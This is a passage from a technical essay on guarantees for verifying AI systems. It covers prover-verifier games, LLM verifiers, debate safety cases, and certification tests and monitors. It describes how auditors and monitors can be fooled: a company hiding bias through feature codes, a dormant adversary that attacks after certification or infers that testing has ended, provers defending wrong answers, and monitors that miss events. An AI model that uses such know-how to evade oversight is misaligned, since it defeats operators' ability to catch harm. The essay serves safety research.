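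The true κ can also grow exponentially. In another of their examples, one class contains a picture in which every pixel is red, and the other contains every picture in which exactly half the pixels are red. With only 20 pixels, κ is 184,756.

*Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (Wäldchen, 2023) offers a reason for optimism, which is that even if a dataset has a high κ, Merlin and Arthur still have to find the features that exploit it. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find the least informative features that still pass given completeness and soundness tests. Under a further conjecture, no efficient algorithm can always get within a factor of roughly m^(1/8) of the worst case, where m is the number of possible features. That factor grows slowly, reaching 10 when m is 100 million.

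This result concerns the hardest datasets, and Wäldchen warns that it doesn't rule out deception. Training a classifier is also intractable in the worst case, yet networks routinely learn real tasks. The fish-and-fruit code is obvious to anyone who looks at the pictures. The paper's claim that Merlin's features will be far from uninformative is therefore too strong. The paper also argues that Merlin and Arthur must learn their code from training data and use it successfully on new data. This makes an accidental code less likely, but it protects less against a company that designs one on purpose.

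### How hard does Morgana have to search?

Suppose 4% of island pictures contain a feature that would convince Arthur he is looking at a boat, and Morgana finds it in half of them, so the measured soundness error is 2%. If Merlin always finds such features in boat pictures, α is 0.5, and dividing the measured error by α gives the true 4%. But measuring α would require knowing how many convincing features Morgana missed.

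A weaker Morgana therefore makes a classifier look sounder. If she tries n features at random out of K, and only one would fool Arthur, she finds it with probability of about n/K. (The paper's formula for this case is upside down, which would make α larger the less she searched.)

Giving Merlin and Morgana equal computing power may not be enough, because the same feature can be easy to find in one class and hard to find in the other. In an example by Wäldchen and colleagues, each picture in the first class has a few non-zero pixels whose values add up to a fixed number. Each has a partner in the second class with the same pixels hidden among many others. Merlin sends all the non-zero pixels of a picture in the first class, and Arthur checks the sum. To fool him, Morgana has to find pixels with the right sum in the partner picture, which is the subset sum problem and NP-hard. Arthur is always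 right and Morgana rarely succeeds, but the features Merlin sends for the first class appear equally in both classes. As with cryptographic backdoors, the tester, here Morgana, faces a much harder search than the other side.

This matters because Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that regulators could require high completeness and soundness from commercial classifiers, such as those that screen job applicants. An auditor would try to fool Arthur with their own Morgana and, if that rarely worked, inspect Merlin's features for race or sex. They say this works only if the auditor's Morgana has as much computing power as the company's Merlin. The company has an incentive to make its Merlin as strong as possible, and the auditor has no direct way to check that α is high.

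### The test data

The theorem requires the true error rates, but the measured rates come from a sample. With 1,000 test inputs per class, a standard correction for chance adds 4.7 percentage points to each error at 95% confidence. In the example with errors of 0.05 and 0.02, this lowers the guaranteed precision from 0.93 to 0.83 when κ and α are both 1. When κ is 6 and α is 0.5, the guaranteed precision falls from 0.75 to 0.43, a level that guarantees no information.

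If the inputs in use come from a different distribution, the errors can rise further, by up to the total variation distance between the two distributions within a class. A feature's precision can change too. In one well-known photograph collection, water strongly indicates the class "boat", so Merlin may correctly send water as an informative feature of that collection, although plenty of water elsewhere has no boats. Wäldchen and colleagues see this as an advantage, because an odd-looking feature that passes the tests shows where a dataset may be biased.

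### Census records and handwritten digits

To test whether a company could hide discrimination, they trained Arthur on American census records to accept only men. Merlin could send one entry from each record and was penalized for sending "sex". They removed the entries for marital status and relationship, which strongly indicate sex.

Without Morgana, Merlin avoided the penalty by sending "education" for men and "working hours" for women as a code, and Arthur still discriminated successfully. When the researchers required soundness of at least 90%, Merlin went back to sending "sex" despite the penalty. A penalty about three times as large made him hide it, but Arthur then got only 45% of cases right, so the discrimination stopped.

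For comparison, they trained ordinary networks to hide the same bias from six popular highlighting methods. None of the methods strongly highlighted the entry that revealed sex. The networks still identified sex with about 98% accuracy, compared with only 75% for a network without access to that entry.

The protection doesn't prevent Arthur from using other features related to sex. When the researchers put back marital status and relationship, Merlin kept "sex" hidden under the larger penalty, but Arthur was still right 71% of the time, mostly by using "relationship". That doesn't contradict the theorem, because "relationship" is informative about sex. A person still has to decide whether relying on it is discrimination.

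The digit experiments compare the guaranteed precision with an estimate of the actual precision. They use pairs of MNIST digits (2 and 4, and 6 and 9), where small features recur often enough to be counted. For example, 13 images shared one of Merlin's features for a 4, and all 13 were 4s. The calculated bound, which assumes that κ and α are close to 1, was always below the estimate.

The bound was close to the estimate for large features but dropped sharply for small ones, partly because Arthur tended to give up on one of the two digits when he saw very few pixels, and the formula uses the worse class. The bound was also too low when Merlin was a trained network and Morgana was a program that ran a new search on each test image, which gave her an advantage. It was closest when both used the same method.

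The researchers take this as evidence that κ and α are moderate, and say that it needs testing on more datasets. The check only works where someone can count how often features recur, and in those cases they can also estimate the precision without the theorem. Nobody can do this check for large photographs, where the theorem would be most useful.

### Concepts instead of pixels

The original method also works poorly on large photographs. *Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) plays the game with concepts instead of pixels. A separate network, the concept encoder, turns each picture into a list of scores. For photographs, the encoder uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to score how well the picture fits each of 10,000 common words and phrases. Merlin and Morgana each choose 32 of these scores to send to Arthur.

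Besides ImageNet, the table covers CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small pictures, and COCOLogic, whose classes are defined by logical rules about the objects in a photograph. Completeness here is the share of all pictures that Arthur classifies correctly from Merlin's selection. Soundness is the share on which Morgana can't make him name a wrong class.

| Dataset | Completeness, pixels | Completeness, concepts | Soundness, concepts | Accuracy of an ordinary network |
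|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 15.3% | 83.3% | 99.99% | 81.5% |
| ImageNet | 35.1% | 67.0% | 99.94% | 76.0% |
| COCOLogic | 42.6% | 75.4% | 97.9% | 65.8% |

Training time also fell from 1.3 days to about 20 minutes on CIFAR-100 and from three days to five hours on ImageNet. Morgana was still essential, because without her soundness fell to 38% on CIFAR-100 and 10% on ImageNet, even though completeness stayed high.

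Part of the gain comes from the encoder rather than the game. In the pixel version, Arthur saw at most 32 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-100 picture, whereas each of the 32 concept scores summarises the whole picture. With all 10,000 scores and no Merlin, Arthur reached 86% on CIFAR-100 and 77% on ImageNet.

The theory has not scaled in the same way. Turan and colleagues state that they don't prove new theorems, estimate κ or α, or calculate the bound. They apply the existing theorem to one class at a time, grouping all the others into a second class.

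For a typical class, the published formula would guarantee nothing useful even if κ and α were both 1. With average completeness on CIFAR-100, it gives a minimum precision of at most 0.83. But each class contains only 1% of the pictures, so a feature that appeared equally often in every class would have an average precision of 0.98.

κ is no easier to limit than before. Turan and colleagues suggest that it can't exceed the number of active concepts in a picture. However, the proof of that limit counts every feature Merlin could send, and a feature here is a set of 32 scores. There are more than 10⁹² ways to choose 32 concepts out of 10,000. In their experiments with computer-generated scenes, where Merlin chooses 12 of 64 pieces of information, there are still about 3.3 trillion.

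The paper cites Merlin and Morgana's shared architecture as evidence that α is close to 1. But this Morgana is a small trained network that chooses all 32 of her concepts at once, and the digit experiments suggest that a program searching each picture separately could be stronger. The paper therefore describes its soundness figures as robustness only against the kind of adversary that was trained.

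### What the concept encoder has to get right

Arthur never sees the picture, so any guarantee would cover only the encoder's scores. If CLIP gives a picture a high score for "crate" because of the warehouse in the background, Merlin can truthfully report that score, and a person will read the explanation as a statement about a crate. Turan and colleagues acknowledge that their method inherits CLIP's biases and cite work showing that such concepts can differ from what experts mean by the same words.

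The names can also hide what Arthur uses, because a person reads the words "fedora" and "rodeo" while Arthur gets precise numbers. Two photographs almost never have exactly the same 32 scores, so in a finite dataset nearly every selection is unique. A unique selection would have a measured precision of 100% whatever the concepts were, because the only picture that contains it is the one it came from. Turan and colleagues therefore think the bound suits encoders with a modest number of discrete concepts better than it suits CLIP.

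Some explanations are nearly circular because the vocabulary includes class names. For example, the most frequent concepts for ImageNet's "candle" class include "candle" and "candles". The concepts for "cowboy hat" are more helpful and include "fedora", "cowgirl", "rodeo", "southwestern" and "boots".

The game doesn't remove misleading patterns from the training data either. Turan and colleagues trained on computer-generated scenes in which, for example, grey cubes appeared in only one class, then tested on scenes without such patterns. On the three-class version, the method's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 94.2%, slightly below the 95.0% of an ordinary network using the same concepts. When 1% of the training scenes lacked the misleading patterns, the method reached 97.1% and the ordinary network 94.8%. Morgana can only choose parts of existing pictures, so she can't show Arthur a counterexample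 that is missing from the data.

### Documents instead of pictures

*Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2025) applies the game to language models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Parcalabescu explains how it works in an essay of the same name. Arthur is the language model. Merlin hides irrelevant sentences and keeps the evidence, while Morgana hides the evidence and keeps whatever still looks relevant. A document of 40 sentences has over a trillion possible selections, so a program hides one sentence at a time and ranks each by how much hiding it lowers the probability of the correct answer.

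Soundness is stricter than in the picture games. Arthur has to say that the document doesn't settle the question. Even a correct answer counts as a failure, because he may have remembered it from training. Across five sets of questions, wrong answers given without sufficient evidence fell by 18 to 20 percentage points compared with standard training.

The method combines the two error rates into one and subtracts that rate's entropy from one bit to get a score. A combined error of 5% gives a score of 0.71, which Parcalabescu describes as a guaranteed minimum for how much of the answer came from the document. The main version of the score uses only questions the model gets right, so it doesn't measure the model's overall accuracy.

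According to the essay, this score needs neither κ nor α. It measures whether the answer depends on the evidence that Merlin keeps and Morgana hides, not whether a single sentence would indicate the answer by itself. Imperfect selection can raise or lower the score, although the essay argues that it can only lower it. If Morgana leaves the evidence in by mistake, the score falls because Arthur answers and the answer counts against him. But if she misses the most misleading selection, Arthur will abstain more often than he would against a stronger opponent. The score may still be correct for the selections tested, but it will be higher than it would be against that opponent.

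## What changes when the verifier is a language model or a person?

Soundness in a classical interactive proof covers every possible prover, so it holds however hard an opponent like Morgana searches. This requires a verifier that carries out its checks exactly, which a program can do for some claims. Language models and people make mistakes, so a guarantee that relies on them also depends on how often they err and whether the prover can cause those errors.

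### A verifier that makes no mistakes

Suppose a model claims that C is the product of A and B, two 1,000 by 1,000 tables of numbers (matrices). Calculating the product the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. Freivalds' check, a standard method, is much cheaper:

1. After receiving C, the verifier picks a column r of 1,000 random digits, each 0 or 1.
2. It calculates A(Br) and Cr, which takes 3 million multiplications.
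3. It accepts C if the results match.

A correct C always passes. If C is wrong, C − AB has a nonzero entry, say in column j. Switching the jth digit of r changes the result for that entry's row, so at most one of the digit's two values can produce a match. A wrong C therefore passes one check with probability at most 1/2, and ten independent checks with probability at most 1/1,024, no matter who or what produced it.

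*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) trains models to convince verifiers of this general kind. A Self-Proving model gives an answer and then replies to the verifier's questions about it. For every input and every prover, even one with unlimited computing power, the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s. The model only has to succeed on average. It is β-Self-Proving if the verifier accepts its answers with probability at least β on inputs drawn from a stated distribution. Its answer to such an input is then correct with probability at least β − s, since wrong answers contribute at most s to the probability of acceptance.

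A distribution shift can therefore make the model useless without making the verifier unsound. On unfamiliar inputs, β might fall to zero, but s stays the same.

Soundness limits s, the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer, but not the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If a model is right on one question in 1,000 and ten checks give an s of 1/1,024, about half of the accepted answers are wrong. Running twenty checks reduces that share to about 0.1%.

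The remaining assumptions are about the claim and the verifier. Someone has to define the correct answer mathematically, write an efficient verifier, prove it sound and run it on a trustworthy machine. In principle, this approach covers any yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. It doesn't cover whether a contract is fair, unless someone first defines fairness formally.

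### Training the verifier

When nobody can write a suitable verifier, developers can train one. In a prover-verifier game, one network learns to produce convincing solutions and another learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) introduced the idea as a way to learn the proof protocol itself. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2025) showed that the equilibria of several such games, where no player can do better by changing its own strategy, correspond to valid proof systems. They warn that these equilibria are hard to reach because they are defined by the worst case, while training usually improves the average case.

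Training a model to write checkable solutions can also make it less accurate. In earlier work by Kirchner and colleagues, a model trained this way solved 60% of school mathematics problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) tries to avoid this loss by splitting the prover in two. A solver finds the answer, and a translator rewrites the solution in a checkable form without changing the answer. A "sneaky" translator, given the correct answer, tries to make the verifier accept a wrong one.

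Their theorem states that the game is at equilibrium exactly when the translator keeps the solver's answers and the verifier is complete and sound. The argument for soundness is that if any wrong solution could get a positive score from the verifier, the sneaky translator would switch to it. This assumes the sneaky translator finds the best wrong solution among all possible texts. The proof also assumes a perfect verifier is available, but a small network may not be able to become one.

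In the experiments, the verifier had 1.5 billion parameters, the translators had 7 billion, and there were two rounds of training. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so its accuracy was almost the same as the solver's (56.9% compared with 57.0%). A version of the older game reached 22.3%, although Kim and Lee say this may be partly because it had no reasoning step before the proof.

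The evidence for soundness is much weaker. In the second round, the sneaky translator needed more training steps to find convincing wrong solutions, which suggests a stronger verifier. But it still found them, so the game hadn't reached the equilibrium in the theorem. Kim and Lee also didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

### The Effective Verifier

*Human-LLM Deliberation as an Interactive Zero-knowledge Proof Protocol* (Zhang and Sedoc, 2025) makes the verifier a person who questions a language model. Its Effective Verifier assumption is that the person can confirm valid replies and spot errors before getting too tired to continue. If a false claim survives each round with probability at most q, and the rounds are independent, it survives T rounds with probability at most qᵀ. With q = 0.5 and ten rounds, this bound is about 0.1%.

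Repeating a check may not help if the rounds aren't independent. For example, some jailbreak suffixes work on every damaged copy of a prompt, so checking more copies doesn't catch them. Similarly, a reviewer who lacks the knowledge to notice half of all false claims will still miss that half after ten rounds.

In their September 2026 revision, Zhang and colleagues drop the independence assumption and allow for human error. Each check needs two numbers. A correctly performed check passes a false claim with probability at most q, and the person performs it correctly with probability at least c. In the worst case, a badly performed check always passes the claim, so the combined limit is

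q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The review starts with an evidence score of 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄. The reviewer accepts the claim when the score reaches 1/δ and rejects it after any failed check. If the claim is false, no check raises the expected score. By Ville's theorem, the chance of ever accepting a false claim is therefore at most δ. If the model replies adequately with probability at least a in each round, a true claim that needs K checks is accepted with probability at least (ac)ᴷ.

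In the worked example, a person either multiplies two matrices directly or runs Freivalds' check five times, with the same total effort. The chance of accepting a wrong product is at most 6.2% with direct multiplication and 3.3% with the five checks. But the chance of accepting a correct product is at least 94% with direct multiplication and only 91% with the five checks. These figures depend on invented values for how difficult each task is. If direct multiplication is half as difficult as assumed, its chance of accepting a wrong product is at most 3.4%, and it meets both targets too.

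Small checks don't always save work. Suppose a conference schedule has to meet 100 requirements, and the organiser checks randomly chosen ones, each correctly with probability 0.9. If only one requirement is violated, q̄ is 0.991, and reaching δ = 5% takes 332 passed checks. Going through the whole list twice would take 200 checks and miss the violation at most 1% of the time. With either method, the guaranteed chance of accepting a schedule that meets every requirement is practically zero, because a single mistaken failure rejects it.

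The value of c must hold after every possible conversation, including one in which the model gives truthful but deliberately confusing replies. An average success rate from a user study wouldn't establish this. Zhang and colleagues say nobody has yet tested whether people can do the checks reliably.

### Language models as verifiers

Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, tested a looser version of the protocol in May with existing models and no extra training. The prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports it with three to five smaller claims. The verifier accepts, rejects or challenges the weakest claim. Sedoc and colleagues measure how often an answer is right if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it, but they don't claim soundness.

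The verdicts were often useful on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. With GPT-5.4 as prover and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini as verifier, 97.6% of the accepted answers were right, compared with 62.8% of the rest. The verifier accepted only 16% of the chemistry answers, all of them right. It accepted 70% of the physics answers, of which 98% were right, and 53% of the biology answers, of which 90% were right, though there were only 19 biology questions. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as prover and Flash-Lite as verifier, 97.3% of the accepted answers were right, but so were 90.7% of the rest.

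The May paper reports that when the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 checked Claude Sonnet 4.6, 77% of questions were accepted and 84.2% of the accepted answers were right. The September revision reports 55% and 93.5% for the same pair. A simpler method, asking Sonnet each question eight times and keeping only unanimous answers, was also competitive. Those answers covered 72% of the questions and were right 91.5% of the time, though this took more model calls.

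Humanity's Last Exam is a much harder collection of expert questions. The table shows the results for the strongest pair, GPT-5.5 as prover and Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier, on 513 questions.

| Subject | Questions | Accepted answers that were right | Other answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 26 | 77.8% | 29.4% |
| Mathematics | 89 | 76.7% | 27.6% |
| Computer science and AI | 66 | 68.6% | 32.3% |
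| Humanities and social sciences | 79 | 61.9% | 37.8% |
| Other | 44 | 52.9% | 18.5% |
| Biology and medicine | 147 | 50.0% | 32.9% |
| Physics | 37 | 33.3% | 18.8% |
| Engineering | 25 | 31.2% | 55.6% |
| All | 513 | 59.0% | 31.0% |

In most subjects, accepted answers were right more often than the others, but acceptance was far from a guarantee. Two thirds of the accepted physics answers were wrong. In engineering, accepted answers were right less often than the others, but each group had only five right answers, so the difference could easily be chance. According to the September revision, the verifier accepted 37% of the prover's wrong first answers.

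Sonnet and Haiku did worse. Haiku accepted 32% of wrong first answers and only 25% of right ones, a difference that could just about be due to chance. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that a verifier given problems too hard for it challenges answers it partly understands and accepts those it can't evaluate. Measuring the difference in accuracy requires knowing which answers are right, as the September paper acknowledges, so Sedoc and colleagues are mistaken when they describe this kind of collapse as a warning that needs no answer key.

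The May test assumed that the prover was honestly defending its best answer. For the September paper, Zhang and colleagues gave Sonnet the correct answers to the GPQA questions and told it to defend wrong ones. Haiku accepted 6.1% of these defences, or 9.1% when Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model. Haiku had accepted more of Sonnet's honest mistakes, 14.9%, probably because those were concentrated on hard questions. An attacker who picked the questions might therefore get much more than 9.1% of wrong answers accepted. Testing only two sets of instructions also can't establish a bound for every prover.

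### Debate

Debate adds a second powerful model to help the weak judge. Suppose a claim rests on ten smaller claims, each of those on ten more, and so on for four levels. A judge who checked everything would have to assess 10,000 claims at the bottom level. In a debate, the opponent picks one claim to dispute as wrong at each level, so the judge assesses only one bottom-level claim.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what would have to be true for debate to make an AI system safe. Its example is an agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. The argument has four steps: training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game, an agent at that equilibrium is rarely wrong, continued training keeps its error rate low during deployment, and a small share of errors can't cause a disaster.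 The last step has to allow for errors that do more harm in combination. If the agent takes 10,000 actions with an error rate of 0.1%, the company must assume that about ten of them are errors that form the most harmful combination available.

These steps rest on three main assumptions:

- *The models explore.* A model could avoid trying certain winning arguments so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule this out and call it a major gap.
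- *Flaws can be found.* A dishonest debater can build an argument with a flaw that neither side can feasibly locate. A newer protocol, in which one model makes claims and the other assigns them probabilities, is meant to prevent this. It gives useful answers only if small changes in those probabilities don't alter the conclusion.
- *Human judgements are good enough.* Random mistakes should average out over training, but shared biases would teach the agent to exploit them. The judge in training is also a model that imitates people, so it has to imitate them accurately.

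Buhl and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet make a strong safety argument this way. In the experiments they cite, debate helped judges when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but it hasn't helped when both had much the same information.

### One prover instead of two

Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two equally able models, one of which is truthful. In July 2026 they proposed protocols with a single prover. They treat a task as a long computation that sometimes asks a person for a judgement, and they let those judgements define what is correct. One of their protocols works roughly like this:

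1. The prover lists every question the computation would ask and the person's answer to each, and commits to the list by sending a short fingerprint of it.
2. It proves that the computation, given these answers, produces the claimed result.
3. The verifier picks some entries at random. The prover reveals them, and the person answers those questions to check them.

The new assumption is that the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the answers change. When ε is 1%, the person checks the listed answers by answering 299 randomly chosen questions, even if the computation involves a million. If more than 1% of the listed answers are wrong, these checks have at least a 95% chance of finding an error. If 1% or fewer are wrong, the result is still correct.

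Some assumption like this is unavoidable. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no efficient protocol of this kind works for every computation, because verifying a result that depends on every answer requires checking every answer.

The paper treats robustness as a natural condition, but its opening example doesn't meet it. Every passage of a legal contract has to be correct, so one bad passage out of 100 changes the verdict. The paper suggests adding redundancy, such as asking several people and taking the majority answer. With five answers per passage, however, changing three of the 500 answers, all about one passage, still reverses the verdict. The computation is then robust only if fewer than 0.6% of the answers change, and the verifier needs about 500 random checks, five times as many as it would need to check each passage once. The method suits questions such as whether most passages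 in a large collection are well written, provided that the result isn't close to the cut-off.

### Provers that can't solve hard problems

The fingerprint in this protocol comes from a hash function, which turns any text into a short string. The function must be *collision-resistant*, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two texts that produce the same string. A prover who could find such pairs could wait to see which entries the verifier picked and then reveal different answers from the ones it had committed to.

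This is *computational soundness*. There may be wrong claims that would pass, but the proof assumes that no prover can find them in a reasonable (polynomial) time. *Statistical soundness* holds even against provers with unlimited computing power. Chen and colleagues give protocols of both kinds. In the table, d is the number of stages in which later questions depend on earlier answers.

| What the task must satisfy | Soundness | Approximate number of questions to the person or database | Unproven hardness assumption |
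|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, with all questions fixed in advance | Statistical | 1/ε | None |
| Robust | Statistical | d/ε | None |
| Robust | Computational | 1/ε | Collision-resistant hashing |
| Answers follow a low-degree polynomial | Computational | 1 | Collision-resistant hashing and Module-SIS |

Module-SIS is the assumption that short solutions to certain systems of equations related to lattices are hard to find. The last protocol needs only one question, but the answer must be the polynomial's value at a random point. A prepared database could supply that value, but a person's judgement probably couldn't.

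In 2026, AI overturned several beliefs about which problems are hard. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. In July, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that one of its models had found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. Neither result affects Freivalds' check, Self-Proving models, Zhang and colleagues' protocol or the two statistical protocols in the table, because their soundness doesn't depend on any problem being hard. The other two don't use the Exponential Time Hypothesis or HAWK. They need collision-finding and Module-SIS to take more than polynomial time, which can still be true if 3-SAT takes less than exponential time. HAWK's keys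 rely on a different lattice problem from Module-SIS, recovering a hidden rotation of a known lattice. The practical security margin may still shrink, because anyone can rewrite the search for a collision as a 3-SAT problem, and a fast enough 3-SAT algorithm would force operators to use longer hashes.

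## What do test results and monitors assume about later behaviour?

An interactive proof checks a claim that the verifier already has, but a company that tests an AI agent wants to know about actions the agent hasn't taken yet. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) separates auditing a model before deployment from monitoring it in use. An audit can end with a certificate that lets the system run, based only on evidence collected before deployment. A monitor keeps collecting evidence while the system runs and can lead the operator to withdraw permission. Singh, whose dormant attacker appeared at the start, proves results about both.

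### A test that stops when it has seen enough

Singh's test watches a series of trials, each of which either produces a harmful event or doesn't. The evaluator chooses two event rates in advance: a reference rate p₀, and a higher rate q that the certificate is meant to exclude. A score starts at 1 and changes after every trial:

- A trial with no event multiplies it by (1 − p₀)/(1 − q), which is more than 1.
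- An event multiplies it by p₀/q, which is less than 1.

The score is a likelihood ratio. It equals the probability of the results so far if the rate is p₀, divided by their probability if the rate is q. The evaluator issues the certificate once the score reaches 1/β, where β is the accepted chance of certifying a system whose rate is q or higher.

In one experiment, p₀ is 0.225, q is 0.88 and β is 0.00625, so the score has to reach 160. Each clean trial multiplies it by 0.775/0.12, or about 6.46. Two clean trials bring it to about 42 and three to about 269, so three are enough.

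To see why the error guarantee holds, suppose the chance of an event on the next trial is r, given everything that has happened so far. The score's expected multiplier is

r × p₀/q + (1 − r) × (1 − p₀)/(1 − q).

This equals 1 when r = q and is less than 1 when r > q. For a system that should fail, the score therefore behaves like a gambler's money in a fair or unfavourable game. Ville's theorem, which also limited the false alarms in the hospital's bet on exchangeability, gives the score at most a β chance of ever reaching 1/β.

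The proof allows one trial to affect the next, as long as the chance of an event never drops below q. The evaluator can also look at the score after every trial and stop at any time. The rule of three requires independent trials and a number of trials fixed in advance.

But the claim in this example is weak. Three clean trials are good evidence that the failure rate is below 88%, though a system that fails half the time has a one in eight chance of passing all three. With unlimited trials, the rule almost surely certifies any system with a constant failure rate of up to 57.8%. Singh calls 88% a diagnostic setting, not a proposed safety threshold.

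A tighter claim needs many more trials. On a second robot task, where the reference rate is 45%, ruling out a rate of 46% would take about 22,942 trials on average, compared with the 40 in the experiment. This assumes that the test certifies a system at the reference rate 95% of the time. The number of trials is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the gap between the two rates, so ruling out 55% would take only about 230.

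### An adversary who waits

Some car makers installed software that kept emissions low during official tests and let them rise on the road. Singh studies an adversary who does the same to an AI system from outside. The adversary can interfere with the system both before and after the evaluator issues the certificate, and sees when that happens. While the adversary does nothing, the evaluator's observations have the same probabilities as they would if nobody were attacking the system.

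The harm this adversary can do follows in four steps:

1. To be useful, the test has to certify an unattacked system with probability at least 1 − γ.
2. A system with an inactive adversary looks the same, so it gets the certificate with the same probability.
3. H trials then go uninspected. The adversary raises the event rate from p to v, which adds v − p expected events per trial.
4. The expected number of extra events is therefore at least H(v − p)(1 − γ).

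With 40 uninspected trials, p = 0.225, v = 0.9 and a 95% chance of certification, that is about 26 extra events.

The formula contains neither β nor the number of test trials. An evaluator who runs 22,942 trials instead of 40 gets a much stronger claim about behaviour during the test, but the same 26 extra events after it. Waiting until the end of the test to issue the certificate doesn't help either. The evaluator could certify fewer systems, but a test that certifies none is vacuous.

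The error guarantee still holds because it covers only the event rate during the test. Srivastava's triggers depend on inputs differing between testing and use, whereas this adversary only needs to know when the test has ended.

### What happened after certification

Singh tried this strategy in RoCo, a simulation in which language models plan the movements of two robots. An event was a plan that brought the robots closer than a set threshold, so the experiment didn't measure collisions. On the first task, the system got its certificate after three clean trials, and 34 of the 36 later trials produced an event. On the second task, 14 of the 31 later trials did. This rate, about 45%, is the same as the reference rate, so there is little sign that the adversary achieved anything there.

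The better evidence comes from the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for AI agents that use tools. Singh tested 48 systems, and all of them passed. Each system then ran four further tasks twice from the same starting point, once with the adversary active and once with it inactive. The active runs had 96 security violations in 192 tasks. The inactive runs had none in 191 tasks, and one more task timed out. If the timeout is counted as a violation, the adversary caused 1.98 extra violations per four tasks, with a 95% interval from 1.67 to 2.29. An earlier trial had measured a violation rate of 50% under attack, for which the formula gives 4 × 0.5 = 2.

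Keeping the certificate secret may not stop this, because a model can sometimes infer that the test has ended. In another experiment, a language model played the adversary without being told when the test ended. Before each task it got a hint about whether the test was still running, and the hint was right 80% of the time. On average, the model put the chance that the test was over at 7% during the test and 74% afterwards. With meaningless hints the figures were 14% and 49%, since the model could still guess from the time that had passed.

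Violations rose from 1.41 to 2.07 per run with the informative hints. This increase is less certain than the change in the estimates. Counting the tasks with unusable outcomes in the least favourable way reduces the increase in violations to 0.28, with an interval that includes zero.

### A monitor that can revoke permission

The formula for extra events assumes that nobody checks the system after certification. Singh drops this assumption by adding a monitor that runs throughout deployment and can stop the system permanently.

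The monitor can again be understood as a gambler, this time betting that the event rate is too high. For a deployment of H tasks, the gambler splits £1 equally among H possible rates, evenly spaced between p₀ and 1. The stake on a rate r grows to r/p₀ times its size after an event and shrinks to (1 − r)/(1 − p₀) times its size after a clean task. The system stops when the stakes total £1/α.

If the chance of an event never exceeds p₀, every bet is fair or unfavourable, and the chance of a false alarm over the whole deployment is at most α. This doesn't require the events to be independent.

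A second bound limits what an attacker can do. If H is at least 8, the number of events can exceed p₀ times the number of tasks completed by at most

√(½H(ln(H/α) + ε)) + 1, where ε = (1 − p₀)/(4p₀).

With 100 tasks, p₀ = 0.225 and α = 5%, the permitted excess is 21.6 events, so there can be at most 44 events in total. With 10,000 tasks, the permitted excess is about 257 events. As a share of the tasks, it falls from 22% to 2.6%, because the number of excess events permitted grows roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, H.

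The bound holds because each of the gambler's stakes starts at £1/H and stays below £1/α until the alarm, so it grows by a factor of less than H/α. If there have been x more events than p₀ predicts over t tasks, the stake closest to the observed rate has grown by a factor of at least about e^(2x²/t), so x must be less than about √(½t ln(H/α)). The ε allows for the distance between the observed rate and the nearest stake, and the 1 counts the event that sets off the alarm.

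This argument uses only arithmetic, like the error bound for adaptive conformal inference, so it also applies to an attacker who can see the gambler's money.

Spreading the stakes across several rates matters because an attacker can evade a bet on a single rate. Suppose the gambler bets everything on a rate of 88% and the attacker keeps the real rate at 50%. Each event multiplies the gambler's money by 3.91 and each clean task divides it by 6.46, so the gambler loses steadily and the alarm will probably never sound. For the best possible attack over 100 tasks, Singh calculated an expected excess of 35.2 events with the single bet and 13.7 with the spread stakes.

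In a live test with 48 deployments of 24 tasks each, the attacker knew the monitor's rule and saw its current score. The average number of violations per deployment fell from 12.00 to 3.81. The monitor stopped 45 of the 48 deployments, and the average number of tasks carried out fell from 24.00 to 12.21.

So nearly half of the work didn't get done. At the original rate of one violation every two tasks, 12.21 tasks would have produced about 6.1 violations, so stopping early explains most of the improvement, about 5.9 of the 8.2 violations avoided. The attacker presumably avoided the rest by holding back to delay the alarm. None of the 48 deployments without an attack set off the alarm, but by the rule of three, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%.

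### What the monitor has to see

The monitor's bounds hold for every model and every attacker, but they cover only recorded events. If the scorer misses a random half of the violations, a true rate of 45% is recorded as 22.5%, which the monitor in the example treats as normal. Singh assumes that nobody can tamper with the scorer. An operator who uses another language model as the scorer has to justify that assumption separately.

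The outcomes also have to become visible in time. If every outcome arrives ten tasks late, the system can carry out ten more tasks after the alarm should have sounded. The test also leaves out attempts that never produce a usable outcome, for example because the program crashes, so an attack that causes crashes instead of recorded violations could go uncounted.

Finally, the operator must be able to survive the harm done before the alarm sounds. In the 100-task example, the alarm can't sound before the third violation. That delay may be acceptable for an agent that makes small refundable payments, but not for one that can empty the account in a single transfer. Wan and colleagues' gate avoids this problem by checking each action before it happens, but it has to identify harmful actions before their results are known.

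If the true rate without an attack is 10% and the operator registers a p₀ of 22.5%, an attacker can add an average of 12.5 events per 100 tasks without exceeding the rate the monitor accepts.

### Detecting failure without the right answers

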